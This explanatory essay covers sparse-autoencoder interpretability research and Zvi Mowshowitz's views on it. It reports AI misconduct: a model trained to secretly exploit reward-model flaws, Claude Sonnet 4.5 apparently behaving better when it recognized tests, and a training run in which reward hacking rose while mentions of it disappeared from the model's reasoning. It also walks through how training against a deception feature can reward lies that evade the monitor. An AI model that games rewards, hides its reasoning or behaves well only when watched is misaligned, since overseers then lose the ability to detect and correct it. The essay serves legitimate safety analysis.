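Asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.89 on average, against 0.17 for the SAEs. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations also beat the SAEs, scoring 0.24. When used to detect concepts, the same subtraction had a 94% chance of ranking a random text that contained the concept above one that didn't, compared with 70% for the SAEs. The competing methods had more than a hundred examples per concept here, whereas the comparison in "Scaling Monosemanticity", which favoured features, used directions made from a handful of examples.

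AxBench put SAEs at a disadvantage in one respect, because it chose features by their labels, which describe the texts that activate a feature rather than its effect on the output. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued later in 2025 that the features that best recognize a concept are rarely the ones that best produce it. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering improved two to three times and became competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. This supports some of Mowshowitz's optimism, but it also means that using a dictionary is harder than finding a feature by name and turning it up or down. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) carried a preliminary study of how to use features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model.

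Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda, tested SAEs on a task that a company might need. In a March 2025 report, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that the detectors had not seen in training. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was almost perfect. A detector that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

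The team also trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and that probe also did worse on unfamiliar requests. This suggests the reconstruction had lost information the detector needed, so choosing better features would not have been enough. The SAEs did help the team notice misleading patterns in its dataset, but the team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority and keep SAEs as one tool among several.

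This is the kind of evidence Casper had asked for, on a task that nobody chose to suit the features. It also counts against Mowshowitz's fixed-cost argument, which depends on a feature being able to replace a purpose-built detector, because here it couldn't. It doesn't count against reading activations in general, since the winning probe read them too.

### Looking for what nobody specified

To build a probe, someone has to specify what it should detect. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025, the investigators didn't know what to look for. The researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that reward models gave recipes with chocolate higher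 scores. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then tried to discover what was wrong with the model.

Three of the four teams succeeded. Their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing responses from the model. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model and had no access to its internals or training data. The exercise shows that SAEs can contribute to a realistic investigation, but not how much, because the unsuccessful team also lacked the training data. A cleaner test would have given two otherwise equal teams the same data and only one of them the SAE.

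Anthropic later used features in a pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the model's September 2025 system card, researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training and found some related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed representations of this kind, Claude was less likely to say it was being tested, and in some tests it misbehaved more. Part of its good behaviour might therefore have depended on recognizing the test. The experiment was informative without having to outperform a baseline, and an instruction to ignore the possibility of a test would itself have mentioned tests. The audit is the best example so far of steering being useful, although it was useful to auditors, and Mowshowitz had mostly imagined customers using it.

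### Features in 2026

Companies have been slower to build the products he described. Gutenberg, a startup that analyses conversations between people and chatbots, comes close to his idea of measuring a meeting's emotions. Its *Interpretability as a new paradigm for data science* proposes running texts through a model and using features to measure qualities such as how much sympathy a chatbot offers. Gutenberg presents SAEs as a way to discover unknown features, but says its production system uses proprietary techniques, so the company's existence doesn't show that SAEs have beaten other methods commercially.

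In March 2026 Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, explained on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* why the company had shifted from SAEs towards the geometric structure of a model's activations. They also described a proof of concept that used probes and further training to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up. The use of probes again supports Mowshowitz's hope of getting information from activations with little compute better than it supports his hope for a dictionary of features that can be turned up or down.

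Researchers are still developing SAEs. In June 2026 a team from Anthropic's fellows programme proposed a new variant in *Circuits Updates* and called SAEs "a valuable tool". The disagreement is now about what interpretability is for. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who tie their work to measurable safety tasks, and "ambitious" ones, who want a full understanding of neural networks from the bottom up. Nanda defended the Anthropic paper in 2024 as an attempt to understand SAEs and show that they scale, and is now a leading advocate of the pragmatic side.

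## What did Mowshowitz think it meant for alignment?

Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Templeton and colleagues hoped that features would eventually help with this by revealing things that a model's behaviour doesn't. They asked whether researchers could monitor features during fine-tuning to notice when the training was making bad behaviour more likely. They also asked which features become active during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and in sleeper agents (models that researchers have trained to behave well until a trigger appears). They left these questions for future work.

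Mowshowitz found the paper's discussion of safety "strangely short" and wrote that it didn't mention most of what he thinks about in such contexts. The discussion consists largely of open questions and warnings against reading too much into the results. It leaves out his main concern, which was what would happen if developers used features to decide how to train a model.

### A test set for safety

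Templeton and colleagues describe a hope that interpretability could become a "test set for safety" and reveal which models will stay safe. In machine learning, a test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training. A model can do well on its training examples by memorizing them, so its test score is better evidence of what it has learned. Good behaviour during training is similarly weak evidence of safety, because a model could act well then and badly once people are using it. For interpretability to work as a test set, features would have to keep their meaning in situations unlike those the autoencoder learned from. The researchers saw some cause for optimism in how their features generalized.

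Mowshowitz agreed it was encouraging that features trained on text also worked on images, both for what this suggested about generalization and because it looked like a great way to work with image models. But some features were strongly active on many images regardless of what the images showed, so the researchers had to remove any that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature then ranked first for a picture of the bridge. Moving from text to images also differs from the change that matters most for safety, where a model starts to behave differently because nobody is testing it.

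Many features also respond to both discussions of a concept and instances of it. The feature for security vulnerabilities, for example, is active on general writing about them and on code that contains them. Developers have few examples of an AI betraying its users, but plenty of writing about the idea, so the researchers hoped that an autoencoder trained on the writing would detect actual betrayal. Mowshowitz wrote that it was "non-obvious" to him that this was good news. He didn't explain why, but false alarms are a good reason for doubt. If the same feature is active when Claude discusses deception and when Claude deceives someone, an alarm based on it will also go off when a user asks for a summary of a spy novel.

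He called testing for safety in this way useful but also "playing with fire". A test set is informative only if it isn't used in training. Reading a finished model's features is an independent test as long as the company doesn't change the model in response. If engineers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, they are training on the test, even if features don't appear in any formula used in training. Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to what Templeton and colleagues had hoped for, but how informative the next such audit is depends partly on what Anthropic did with the findings.

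### Why optimization pressure worried him

Optimization pressure pushes a model in training towards whatever its developers measure and reward. Claude 3 Sonnet had never been under such pressure over how its activations looked to an autoencoder. Anthropic trained the autoencoders after the model, so nothing they found could have changed Claude's weights. Mowshowitz wrote that Claude was, metaphorically, choosing its internal states without regard to what would happen if someone looked inside. He said it mostly used concepts that people could understand and was incapable of hiding them, but warned that "that too might change."

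He was a little too generous about Sonnet, because the dictionaries lacked so many concepts that plenty could have gone unnoticed without any hiding. His argument about what comes next doesn't depend on this, and a toy example is enough to show how it works. Suppose that a company finds a deception feature with a reading f, and trains a new model to get the highest possible score, where

score = task reward − f

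Suppose also that a lie earns the model 1 point more task reward than the truth, perhaps because users prefer to hear it.

| What the model does | Task reward | Reading f | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lies, representing the lie along the feature's direction | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Lies, representing the lie in some other way | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the penalty, lying scores 1 and honesty scores 0. With the penalty, the ordinary lie scores worst, as the company intended, but a lie that doesn't register on the feature scores best. Neither the honest model nor the one with the unregistered lie is penalized, so the penalty doesn't favor honesty over that lie. This can happen without the model planning it, because training makes many small changes to the weights in whatever direction raises the score, and the later layers can learn to use the lie in its new form.

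The table doesn't show which behaviour the model would learn. A hidden lie would gain nothing if honesty earned as much task reward, and even if lying earned more, the model may learn honesty first. But the company can no longer treat a low reading as good evidence of honesty, because it has trained the model to produce low readings. Mowshowitz feared that the correlations people were counting on would break "exactly when we need them most", and in ways that were hard to detect. He noted that the paper's list of limitations omitted this problem.

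He thought that steering for everyday purposes would encourage companies to build models with readable features. A company that sells a slider for brevity, for example, needs a feature that reliably represents brevity. He thought that using features as a control mechanism or a safety strategy would encourage the opposite "in important senses". That is plausible as a point about incentives, but whether the feature readings are used in training matters more than the purpose. Holding a deception feature at zero in a finished model doesn't train the model. If a company trained a model to score highly on a humour feature, though, it might well get jokes that activate the feature but aren't funny.

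### The most forbidden technique

Mowshowitz turned this worry into a rule in a March 2025 post called "The Most Forbidden Technique". The technique is training an AI with interpretability tools. He argued that developers should train on a model's final output, but never on the method it used to get there or on what their tools reveal about that method. Developers use those tools to discover when a model is misbehaving, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, had made the same point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

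The rule also covers the reasoning that many newer models write out before they answer. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

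Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks went from about 11 to about 46 for every 100 hacks at the start. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

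Mowshowitz had warned about this pattern, but it may be harder to produce with features. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its written reasoning, but it presumably has to represent the shortcut somewhere in its activations. The run provides no evidence about how easily training could move that information to where features don't detect it.

According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake more than once. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning.) One danger is that later models may partly inherit the habit of obscuring their thinking if a company uses the affected models to teach them how to reason. The same critics acknowledge that Anthropic's case for its models' safety relied little on written reasoning.

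### The case for training on internals anyway

In 2026 Goodfire openly set out to do something close to what Mowshowitz had forbidden. Its programme, called "intentional design", aims to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. In Goodfire's work on hallucinations, the model corrects or retracts claims that probes have flagged as doubtful. One further probe grades the corrections, another grades the retractions, and Goodfire uses the grades as the reward for more training. To guard against the problem in the table, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the new model's text. Changes inside the new model therefore can't directly distort the probes' readings, although changes in what it writes still might.

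Nanda defended research of this kind. He argued that all training rewards some stand-in for what developers want, and he saw no fundamental reason to allow stand-ins based on behaviour but forbid those based on internals. Some goals, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching, may be easier to specify using the model's internals. He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe during training, because they might produce a model that is hard to probe at all, whereas after training against a fixed probe, researchers can probably make a new one that works. He also questioned how much there was to lose, since he didn't yet trust any existing lie detector.

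One critic replied that developers need to keep at least one detector out of training. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if they train on that, they can still check the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to vanish, they may only have taught the model to hide it. Nanda answered that there are many tools for checking internals, and that training that breaks one may leave others intact. In experiments so far, some models trained against a monitor have learned to behave better and others have learned to evade it, depending on the set-up.

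Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, accepts Mowshowitz's rule for language models, unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers a long shot. But in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) he argues that the human brain does something similar without making its own readings unreliable. People feel bad when they believe that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must be responding to beliefs. He thinks this works because the reward changes people's desires without directly changing the beliefs it responds to, a separation that language models lack. Byrnes later added the caveat that if a brain-like AI happened on a form of deception that went undetected, training would still teach it to repeat that deception.

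Nanda is right that how much damage this training does is an empirical question, so Mowshowitz's "never" is too strong. Not training on a tool is still a sensible default when a company relies on that tool to decide whether a model is safe. Anyone who wants to do so should first have to show that an independent check will still work afterward.

### Progress, but "far behind schedule"

Mowshowitz called the paper mostly good news but worried that people would become overconfident. They might treat interpretability as solved, or as on track, when the field had made some progress but was still "far behind schedule". He thought that knowing about many features was a long way from what safety required, even if later work showed that people could steer with them and reliably work out what each one meant.

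Later research has supported his caution. According to Astral Codex Ten, researchers who looked more closely at features that had seemed precise found them much vaguer. A feature they thought meant "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams that mapped the same model also got different results.

In The New York Times, Kevin Roose presented the paper as good news that could help with AI's "black box" problem, where even developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. Mowshowitz found the article reasonably accurate but worried that it made the advance look bigger than it was. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, told the newspaper that many challenges remained, but that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock".

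### The dispute over "safety washing"

Casper wrote that he was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", work that makes a company look responsible without making AI safer, explained Anthropic's interpretability research better than practical safety did. He called the experiments brilliant, but objected to sweeping statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He complained that the paper omitted earlier work on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network seems to have a clear meaning only because of the texts that researchers happened to examine. Peer reviewers might have caught such problems, but Anthropic doesn't submit this research to them. Casper suspected the company of orchestrating the Times article, though he credited Roose with covering the work's limitations.

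Mowshowitz defended the researchers more than the company. He was "rather confident" that the safety team mainly wanted to make real progress, and was confused about how anyone could conclude otherwise. But he agreed that the paper often put "the best possible foot forward" and that Anthropic made it too easy for people to draw the wrong conclusions. He thought Olah and his colleagues were careful in their own comments, but that "the overall package has issues". He was also troubled by how Anthropic talks about policy, because he thought it reliably dismissed as too ambitious anything that might work. Even so, he considered the paper's presentation more responsible than average for the field.

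Anthropic's later actions favour Mowshowitz's view of its motives. It used features to audit its own models and published the awkward finding about how Sonnet 4.5 behaved in tests. These actions don't settle whether Anthropic presented the work fairly, but the two men disagreed less about that than the phrase "safety washing" suggests.

Casper's evidence that hype did harm included two statements by outsiders. In 2023 a poster called Renji responded to Anthropic's earlier interpretability paper with a thread that went viral. Casper summarized it as claiming that interpretability would be solved and safe models were bound to follow, which Mowshowitz called "Obvious Nonsense". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Britain's House of Lords that advocates of AI safety guidelines often bring up the black box problem, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this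 issue". Mowshowitz wrote, "This is lying. This is fraud. Period."

Under Casper's post, a commenter said it was unfair to blame Anthropic for a16z's statement. Olah had said that challenges remained, and "Scaling Monosemanticity" included the caveat that its methods might not be getting at "the fundamental thing we care about". Another commenter thought a16z was telling "bald faced lies" and hadn't been misled by anyone. Casper called these points "basically fair", but he still wanted to know where the misconception had come from. He suggested that researchers should write defensively when others are likely to misuse their words, though he allowed that this might not be worth the effort.

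The commenters were right about a16z. The firm made its statement before "Scaling Monosemanticity" came out, so only earlier research could have inspired it, and Anthropic's earlier paper was about a tiny one-layer model. No careful reader of that paper could have told Parliament that the black box problem was solved, and more modest wording from Anthropic would probably not have stopped a firm willing to say so. Casper's advice makes more sense for enthusiasts like Renji, who might have written a different thread if the announcement had been more cautious.
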